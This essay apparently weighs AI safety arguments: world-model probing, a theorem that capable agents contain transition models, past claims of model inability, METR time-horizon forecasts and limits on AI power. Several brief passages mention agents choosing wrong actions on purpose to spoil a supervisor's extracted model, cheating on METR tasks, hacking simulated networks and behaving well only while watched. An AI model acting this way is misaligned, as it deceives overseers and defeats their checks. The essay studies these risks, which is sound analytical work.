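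Probes could read the grid equally well with and without the examples, so the examples did not give the models a better map. They moved the map's encoding within a model's activity to a direction almost at right angles to the old one. Erasing the map with the examples present damaged the answers more than it did without them, relative to erasing something random. The examples had helped the models use what they already encoded. Matsutani and colleagues note that this accounts for only part of the improvement, because the models also picked up shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely answers.

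Anyone who tested these models without examples would have recorded an inability that a longer prompt partly removed. An inability argument has to rule out this kind of gap between measured and actual ability. Probes could help, because if a model encodes everything a task requires but still fails, a tester has reason to suspect that a better prompt or a little training would bring out the ability.

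### States and actions

Nearly all of these experiments concern state representations. Li and colleagues leave actions for later work, and Matsutani and colleagues say that their results cover only the fixed structure of a world. LeCun claims that language models lack a transition model, so someone could accept every positive result so far and still agree with him.

The gap is narrower than that suggests, because a network that tracks states can also forecast the result of an action that something else supplies. To track the discs through move 20, the Othello network has to compute how move 20 changed the board. If a person adds an imaginary move 21 to the list, the network will update its board as if somebody had played it, and a probe could read off the result. A language model that reasons in writing can supply the action itself by writing down a possible step and then reading what it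 wrote. How well this works will depend on how reliably the model tracks states, and the grid results for GPT-5 give reason to doubt that reliability.

There is also some evidence that language models plan ahead. Anthropic researchers have found that Claude 3.5 models contain circuits (groups of components that carry out one job) that plan the structure of a poem. But planning a poem does not require predicting what another person or a machine will do.

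A convincing test would apply the criteria to an action that nobody has taken. Researchers would look inside an agent for the predicted result of a command it is considering, check that they can't read that result straight from the prompt, then alter the prediction and see whether the agent chooses a different command. Until someone does this in a large model, the case for transition models rests mainly on what agents manage to do and on a theorem about agents that can reach many goals.

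### Whether a world model would be enough for understanding

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that researchers searching for world models are looking for the wrong thing. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input and starts the machine, and one domino never falls. An explanation based on a perfect model of every domino would be that its neighbours never fell either, and so on back to the start, whereas a person who understands the machine would say the domino stayed standing because 641 is prime.

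Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about mathematics. Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know not only whether each step of a proof is valid but also why the steps come in that order. Until they know why, the proof seems arbitrary to them. A third example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Someone could picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they think that such a person has not understood the theory.

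One could reply that "641 is prime" is just another fact a world model can include. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a world model can include anything, the idea explains much less and becomes hard to test. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a successful probe as proof of understanding. They argue only that world models are a poor measure of whether AI systems understand, not that AI systems can't understand.

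Their examples also suggest what the missing ingredient would add. Someone who knows about primes can predict what the machine will do with 643 dominoes without following any of them, and can recognise another machine that does the same job with marbles. People can test for these abilities, and also for the ability to pick out the key step in a proof and outline the proof, which Gupta and Pruthi list among the signs of understanding. The small network that learned to add on a circle had made a little progress in this direction, because it had replaced separate cases with a principle.

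The objection gives little reason for reassurance. An attacker who could predict every domino would know which one to remove to stop the machine, even without having heard of prime numbers.

### What remains of the premise

The Othello network shows that a network trained only to predict sequences can form a model of what underlies them. Othello is a small game, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that such training can never produce a model of this kind. The large language models that researchers have examined closely also use more than surface patterns in text, since changing a concept encoded in them changes what they write. A model may still rely on surface patterns for a particular answer, because it can use a shortcut for one question and a general rule for another.

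The claim that language models lack a complete and reliable world model has held up much better. Every chess network tested had gaps that an opponent could find, and GPT-5 made errors navigating a grid of 16 or 25 words. But most of the detailed failures come from networks thousands of times smaller than a commercial model, trained from scratch on one narrow task. These failures show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a sound world model, but they can't establish how often current frontier models lack one.

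The experiments so far cast doubt on the flat denial that language models contain transition models, but show little more than that. They barely affect the debate about grounding. The Golden Gate Bridge feature links words to photographs, but Bender and Koller always allowed that mixed training data might make this possible. The Othello network represents a board without having had any contact with physical discs. Aims and accountability are separate matters, and a probe for board positions provides no evidence about either.

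These results affect the two kinds of safety argument differently. They undermine the argument that language models are safe because they have no world model, which holds only if no model that could do harm has one, and some do. The case against using a model in patient care depends only on its world model being unreliable in places nobody has mapped, and there is good evidence for that in the systems tested so far. The same unreliability does little to protect a computer network, because an attacker who fails can try again.

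## Whether capability can grow without a world model

Researchers who look inside networks have so far learned little about transition models, which represent how an agent's actions change its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved, without examining networks' internals, that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of long goals must have learned such a model, whatever its design or training.

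In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without internal representations. Developers have since built agents along these lines that handle many kinds of tasks. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that, under their assumptions, such agents can't become fully general without learning a transition model.

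### Environments, goals and failure rates

An environment in the theorem consists of states, actions and a table that gives the probability P that taking a given action in one state leads to another. A world model here means an approximation of this table, or a transition model. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent always sees which state it is in and never chooses actions at random.

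A goal is a series of sub-goals that the agent must reach in order, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one example, a robot can deal with a broken machine by repairing it in a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each is to work.

The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72 per cent of the time. The same δ must hold for every goal up to depth n, so an agent with δ = 0.9 may fail most of the time, but it must still achieve each of these goals at least a tenth as often as the best possible agent would.

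### How an agent's choices give away probabilities

The proof never looks inside the agent. It works by offering the agent either-or goals and noting its first action.

Suppose a robot can push a stiff door any number of times, and each push has a 30 per cent chance of opening it. An experimenter gives the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in 50 pushes, or press a red button and then have the door open more than k times in 50.

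If k is 5, red is the better bet, because the door will almost certainly open more than five times. If k is 30, green is better. The experimenter gradually raises k and notes where the robot changes from red to green. The best possible robot changes at 15, and 15 out of 50 is 0.3. The experimenter has now worked out the probability that a push opens the door from the robot's choices, without watching any pushes. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole table.

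A less competent robot may change at the wrong point. With δ = 0.9, it can choose the worse button as long as that button offers at least a tenth of the better one's chance of success. With 50 pushes, it could change anywhere from 11 to 19, which gives estimates between 0.22 and 0.38. With 5,000 pushes, the estimates would have to lie between about 0.29 and 0.31. The share of openings would stay very close to 30 per cent, so a robot that chose the wrong button would almost never succeed, which even δ = 0.9 doesn't allow. So an agent that usually fails must still have accurate information if it keeps some chance of success at every long goal.

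### The bound

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability obeys

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, where the bound is loosest, it gives:

| Depth n | Attempts at the action | Bound if δ = 0.1 | Bound if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, and the first choice uses one more. If δ = 0, the bound equals the standard error from performing the action once per attempt and counting the results. Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.9 triples the bound, and making the goals about nine times as long offsets the increase.

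Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171, for the least experienced agents and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, for the most experienced agents and much longer goals. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. However, these agents already built explicit models and planned with them, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model but doesn't test whether agents built without one acquire it as they improve.

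### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem covers agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Even a perfect agent of this kind needs no transition model, because it only has to know which action is best for each target. If a doctor always picks the better of two drugs, those choices alone don't show whether the success rates are 90 and 80 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent.

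A base language model is a poor match for such an agent, even though pre-training scores each prediction separately. The one-step agent outputs only an action, while a base model outputs a probability for every possible next token. If the model's training text includes records of people typing commands into a computer, predicting the computer's output means estimating how likely each result of a command is. Those estimates are transition probabilities, at least for what the records show. The second theorem also shows only that a one-step agent doesn't need a transition model, and the agent may still have one. The Othello network learned to track the board even though its training scored one move at a time.

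The first theorem concerns only what a system can achieve, so a model's training target doesn't matter to the argument once someone runs the model as an agent. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, point out that language modelling can count as imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying someone else's decisions. An engineer who describes how she fixed a server, for example, was pursuing a goal that took many steps. If a model imitates such engineers well enough to reach enough of these goals, the first theorem applies to it, provided the environment meets the other assumptions. Reinforcement learning on long tasks develops the same ability more directly, because it rewards the final outcome.

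### Chance and partial observation

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, and agents rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the theorem to both cases.

The extension to agents that choose at random requires δ to be below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between the red and green buttons would have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet an observer could learn nothing from its choices. The claim about agents that usually fail therefore doesn't apply to agents that randomise. The bound is also looser, at about 0.12 for depth 101 and 0.032 for depth 1,001 when P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

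The result for partial observation is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes attributes this to the goals referring to the true states and the agent having unlimited time. Only the agent's first choice depends on P. After that, it can wander at random until it has performed the action often enough, and it may reach the goal without ever knowing it has. If an experimenter defined goals by what the agent can observe, even an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

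*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies goals that concern observations. An agent that succeeds at them must be able to predict much of what it will observe after given actions, and must remember enough of the past to do so, but it may not have the true transition probabilities. If two situations look the same now but call for opposite bets, an agent that treats them alike will do badly on one of them. Nayebi's result seems the more relevant one for language models, since an agent inside a company's network knows that network only through the replies to its commands. It could predict those replies well and still be wrong about how the network produces them.

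### What follows for safety arguments

Under the theorem's assumptions, AI systems can't do months of skilled work in many settings without a transition model, which lets them foresee what their actions will do. Someone who expects AI systems to do such work, but thinks them harmless because they lack this model, has to give up one of these beliefs or explain which assumption fails.

The theorem supports part of LeCun's argument. He holds that pursuing a goal through many unfamiliar steps takes a transition model, and Richens and colleagues come close to proving it. But his reassurance then depends on the forecast that agents built on language models will keep failing at long and varied goals, as they will if language models can't acquire a transition model. If the agents stop failing, he can't defend the premise that they lack such a model by pointing out that their developers trained them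 on text.

A specialised system could be superb at one harmful task and have almost no information about the rest of its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer who initially knows nothing about an environment would learn about it from seeing the best policy for a single reward. The answer, in bits, is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store six letters. A full description of how actions lead from one state to another contains 1,900 independent probabilities.

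The theorem also weakens some arguments for caution. If an agent succeeds at long and varied goals, it is harder to object that it can't predict the ordinary results of its actions. But it may still fail to predict rare ones. Suppose an action destroys a company's records once in 1,000 times. With n = 1,001 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.0015, which is larger than the accident's probability, so an agent could treat the accident as impossible and still meet the condition. The theorem is therefore compatible with the argument that agents should be kept away from a power grid because of rare disasters.

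Richens and colleagues also suggest using their method for safety: a supervisor could extract a model of the environment from an agent without access to its internals, and use it to check plans. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when supervisors would need it most. But the method relies on the agent trying to succeed, so an agent that deliberately chose wrong actions would make the extracted model inaccurate.

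They also derive a limit on capability from the theorem. If nobody can learn how an environment behaves, no agent can reliably achieve goals that take many steps in it. This offers some reassurance about domains that really are unpredictable, and it doesn't depend on a weakness specific to language models.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof requires a path from every state to every other because the robot in the example has to return to the door repeatedly. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an environment with irreversible steps. The real world contains such steps, including deleting the only copy of a file or killing someone, and they matter most in an argument about catastrophe. The theorem also assumes fixed probabilities, but people who defend a network change the network once they notice an attack.

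Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's behaviour encodes a transition model, and leave open whether the agent plans with it. A printed list of the best action for every goal and situation would pass their test, because an experimenter could calculate the transition probabilities from it. No real network could store such a list for long goals, since the number of possible goals grows faster than exponentially with depth. A network that did well on all of them would probably have to calculate its choices from something more compact, though this is a reasonable inference and not part of the proof. Whether the agent plans or looks up its actions hardly affects how dangerous it is, because both methods would produce the same actions.

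Developers can encourage a model to use what it has learned. *EVOKE* (2026) describes training language-model agents by keeping the situation fixed and changing only the goal. When two goals require different actions, a rule based on the situation alone can't pick the right action for both. The model does better by relating what each action does to what the current goal requires. This training might help models use the "inert" maps that Lepori and colleagues found.

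The theorem does not address grounding, since its states could be squares on an imaginary board. It does not address aims either, because the experimenter supplies every goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a drone that could deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Both deliveries would require much the same transition model. Nayebi makes no claim about whether capable agents have experiences.

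### How a sceptic can accept the theorem

A sceptic can accept this mathematics but deny that present agents are competent enough for it to apply. The competence condition is severe. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no agent can meet it if the agent is less than optimal, never randomises and considers only the current state. For any δ below 1, such an agent will do worse than δ allows on some goal, provided the goals can be long enough.

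Longer goals guarantee a better world model only while the agent stays reliable enough to reach them. Suppose an agent matches the best possible one except for a 1 per cent chance, at each sub-goal, of a slip that ruins the whole attempt, so that 1 − δ = 0.99ⁿ at depth n. For P = 0.5, the bound is 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.12 at depth 101, but 3.4 at depth 1,001, which rules out nothing. If the agent slipped only once in 1,000 sub-goals, the bound could fall as low as 0.037.

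Published test results seldom show whether an agent meets the condition. Developers mostly report average success, which can hide goals the agent always fails. Nayebi proves a version of the theorem for averages, but its error bound doesn't shrink to zero as goals get longer. For an agent with an average shortfall of 10 per cent, the bound on average error never falls below about 0.1. Many tests also repeat one goal. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network every time, but an agent can succeed at a single goal with little information about everything else. Measured task lengths don't show whether an agent meets the condition either, because hours of human work don't convert into a number of sub-goals.

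Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent one transition at a time. They prove that if an agent does reliably well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices encode an accurate estimate of that transition's probability. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door where their agent had passed this test, and it consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper where it had failed, it often went round in loops. The method requires the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, so it suits simulators better than open-ended work.

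Khetarpal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents that follow instructions given in words. They prove that an agent able to carry out a set of basic instructions, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, must have a partial model covering those actions. They also consider language models too inaccurate to serve as full world models for planning. In tests with a simulated robot arm, they got better results by querying a language model only about actions that were likely to work.

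A sceptic can therefore hold that present agents have accurate transition models of some parts of their environment but not others. This fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were good at hacking but wrong about the scorer. The view is defensible but offers little reassurance, because an attacker only needs an accurate model of the parts that lead to its target.

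## How long claims about what models cannot do have lasted

A sceptic's claim that today's agents know too little about their surroundings to be dangerous can go out of date. People have made such claims for years, often in print, so anyone can check how they turned out. Some failed within months, while others, especially claims about physical skill, have held for a long time.

### A record of claims

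People remember famous predictions partly because they failed, and a list of failures alone would make every claim about limits look wrong. The table therefore includes claims that still stand and one that is too vague to score. The last two rows are test results, one from METR, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and one from the research group Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

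| Date | Claim | Grounds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Marcus: language systems are "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose" | None in the quotation | Names no test, so nobody can score it |
| July 2020 | Bender and Koller: "three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM" | Arithmetic requires connecting language to something outside it | Failed |
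| January 2022 | LeCun: even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object moves with the table under it | No text explains this | Failed in 2023, with a qualification |
| May 2022 | Marcus: in 2029, AI will not be able to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" | Unusual situations defeat current systems | Stands |
| October 2026 | LeCun: no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training | Physical events are harder to predict than language | Stands |
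| November 2026 | METR: models designed no evaluations that its staff found useful | Staff scored the designs | Stands |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI: none of six models meets its standard for an employee | Trial on its own work | Stands |

The arithmetic claim failed fastest. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the sum five times and got the answers seven, six, ten and five, and once a story with no number in it. But OpenAI had published its GPT-3 results in May 2020, some weeks before the paper appeared at a July conference. Given a few solved examples, GPT-3 scored 100 per cent on two-digit addition. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, so it was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition.

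A little over a year after LeCun gave his example on Lex Fridman's podcast, GPT-4 answered such questions easily. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, so LeCun could reply that its answers did not test his claim about learning from text alone. But by using the name "GPT-5000", he implied a limit on that whole line of models, and no such limit appeared.

The forecast about the cook is one of five that Marcus made for 2029 in an open letter to Elon Musk. Another was that AI would not be able to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. That forecast looks less likely to hold, since about 45 per cent of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proofs in such a form, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). However, those were a model's own proofs, and Marcus's forecast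 covers proofs by any author.

The claim about physical skill is much older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests than to make it perceive and move like a one-year-old. Robots have improved greatly since then, yet LeCun was still making much the same point 38 years later.

Seven entries are too few to give a failure rate, and they are not a random sample. The claims from autumn 2026 have also had only weeks to fail. The record does suggest that claims about computer tasks with a quick, definite answer are the riskiest to rely on.

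### Forecasts that were too fast, then too slow

People who expected rapid progress have been wrong too. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that by August 2025 models might succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, acknowledged that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. GPT-5, the best model that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes on that measure, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A commenter there noted that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, had predicted a score of 85 per cent on a test of fixing software bugs by the end of August, when the best score was about 75.

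The next forecasts instead underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the leader would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was about 2.

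### What a high score leaves out

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, lasted about 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

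Percentages like these are a poor basis for forecasts. The score rose almost twentyfold, but it can't double again, and the test can no longer measure any improvement. A record in one field also doesn't imply a record in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra also set a record on Epoch's combined index of mathematics tests but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index.

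*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

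Ordinary errors could produce a drop of that size. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting five answers in a row right is 0.97⁵, which is also about 86 per cent. Such errors matter much more to a hospital, which asks the same sort of question thousands of times, than to an attacker, who can try again.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

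Forecasters often use task lengths because, unlike percentage scores, they have no upper limit. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human completion time. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve shows a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

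The curve has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, which makes b about 0.8. Extending the curve gives it about a 27 per cent chance on an eight-hour task. The curve also implies that GPT-5 would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about half a minute, though METR has not tried to measure performance on tasks that short. A model can therefore be too unreliable to work alone for an hour and still have a fair chance of completing an eight-hour task.

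Retrying a task helps less than a model's average success rate suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker would gain from retrying only on the tasks with mixed results.

METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had doubled about every 196.5 days since 2019. They have doubled faster since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's figure at about 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158.

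The horizons of the latest models are much less certain than the pace. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the longest tasks. METR has since marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

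ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in horizon may also require different amounts of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, finds that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for models than 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

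### Work that is harder to score

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that a program can check. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse where the work called for judgement. They designed no useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

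OpenAI's figures for its own research are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to dispute the forecasts. For models that METR has not measured, forecasters estimate horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent success, these estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its real work, which he puts at about 12 minutes, and 41 times the horizon Google found in its own.

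This is a serious objection to treating a benchmark horizon as a measure of which jobs a model can do. But the 80 per cent figure is sensitive to flawed tasks, which Naam discusses in reply to his critics. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible as set, no agent could reach 80 per cent. The comparison also matters less for hacking than for office work, because a program can check whether a break-in succeeded, as it can check the results of METR's tasks.

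### Forecasts side by side

The best-known recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* and revised its dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), and from Sentinel, a forecasting group whose change of mind Nextgov/FCW reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). OpenAI set itself a target in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader group of 2,778 AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The current pace at two companies is also relevant to these dates. METR examined Anthropic's in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Google DeepMind reported on its own, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

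| Who | When | Forecast or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Late 2023 | Even odds by 2047 that machines outperform people at every task |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Google DeepMind | October 2026 | No significant speed-up in its own AI progress |
| METR | November 2026 | Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 |
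| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI in about 2028, previously 2031 |

These rows describe different events, so an average of them would not be meaningful. The survey is three years old, and its forecast date was 13 years sooner than that of a similar survey one year earlier. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, but its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. If the speedup is smaller than estimated, the forecast has less support.

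METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Readers can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

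Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both findings can be right because they concern different companies. Google's may also have gone out of date quickly. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

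Researchers also disagree about how far to extrapolate the acceleration in AI research. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but has only moderately changed his view of what would follow. Better AI supplies more research labour, but he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit what that labour achieves.

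### How long a premise has left

The earlier formula for how long an inability argument lasts also works for any other premise about a measured ability:

time left = doubling time × log₂(gap)

Suppose a model would become dangerous if it could complete tasks eight times as long as it can now, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. An eightfold increase takes three doublings, so the premise that models can't complete such tasks lasts 12 months.

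If legislators responded with a rule that took effect 18 months after it passed, the length of tasks models can do would double 4.5 times in between. Models could then do tasks about 23 times as long as on the day the rule passed (2^4.5 ≈ 23), and the premise would have failed six months before the rule took effect.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the answer depends on each:

| Change to the example | Time left |
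|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Task length doubles every seven months | 21 months |
| The present level is really 2.3 times higher than measured | 7 months |
| The present level is really 2.3 times lower than measured | 17 months |
| The gap is a hundredfold | 27 months |
| Each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last | 10 months |

A much larger margin adds little time. Widening the gap from eightfold to hundredfold adds only 15 months. The required reliability matters nearly as much. GPT-5's horizon at 50 per cent reliability was about 5.5 times its horizon at 80 per cent, so if harm required 80 per cent reliability, a model with the same curve would need about ten more months. A defender should be cautious about counting on those months, because many attacks need to succeed only once.

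### When the extrapolation fails

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which is not guaranteed. In the last row of the table, each doubling is shorter than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take only 20 months in total. Taken literally, this means task length would then be infinite. Some limit has to slow the growth before that point, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

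It also assumes that danger rises smoothly with the quantity measured, but the success rate on AISI's hardest simulated network jumped from zero to 100% between two OpenAI models. A trend in one kind of work is also weak evidence of the level in another. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, each tenfold difference corresponds to about 13 months of progress. Nobody has a comparable series of measurements to extrapolate for cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

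The calculation can't be applied to claims about meaning, because it needs a gap measured in some unit, and meaning in Bender and Koller's sense can't be measured in hours of software work or any other unit. When GPT-3 answered the sum, their prediction failed and their theory lost some support. They could still say, consistently with their definition, that the model did not know what "eight" meant, but they could not use that claim to predict its next wrong answer.

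## Safety arguments that hold whether or not models understand

Claims about what models can't do keep going out of date, and nobody can measure claims about meaning, so safety arguments that depend on neither would be useful. One such argument is that society can limit the power of AI systems however clever they become. A much less comforting one is that a system can do harm without understanding anything. A third is that society can hold people and companies responsible for what they deploy, whatever happens inside the model. Each of these arguments relies on some other premise, which can also fail.

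### Limits on power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known reassuring argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, expect it to have profound effects, and accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can stop very capable systems from gaining a dangerous amount of power.

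Part of their case is that people adopt new technology slowly. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric generators gained little at first, and took about 40 years to work out that they had to reorganise the whole factory around the assembly line. Hospitals have reason to be slow too. Epic, a software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly depended on doctors having already suspected the condition. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises his related point that developers have to wait for evidence from real use, and that people may not want to be guinea pigs while developers fix a system's bugs.

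The other part of their case is control. Operators can give a system access only to what its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. They can also audit it, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. These measures work the same way whether or not the system understands anything.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument, as the journalist Derek Thompson has roughly done. Kapoor and Narayanan give one reason to separate the two arguments in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they concede that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational change. Protection from misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than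 attackers, and on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. This part of their reassurance therefore assumes that governments will take resilience measures they have mostly failed to take so far.

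It also depends on limits to capability more than the comparison with electricity suggests:

| Part of the argument | What has to be true of AI's abilities |
|---|---|
| Businesses adopt AI slowly | Nothing in particular |
| Operators restrict what a system can reach | It can't break the restrictions |
| A system must do well in minor work before anyone trusts it with more | It can't behave well only while people are watching |
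| Society can absorb attacks | AI doesn't help attackers much more than defenders |
| People keep control by using AI themselves | AI acting alone isn't much more capable than people who use it |

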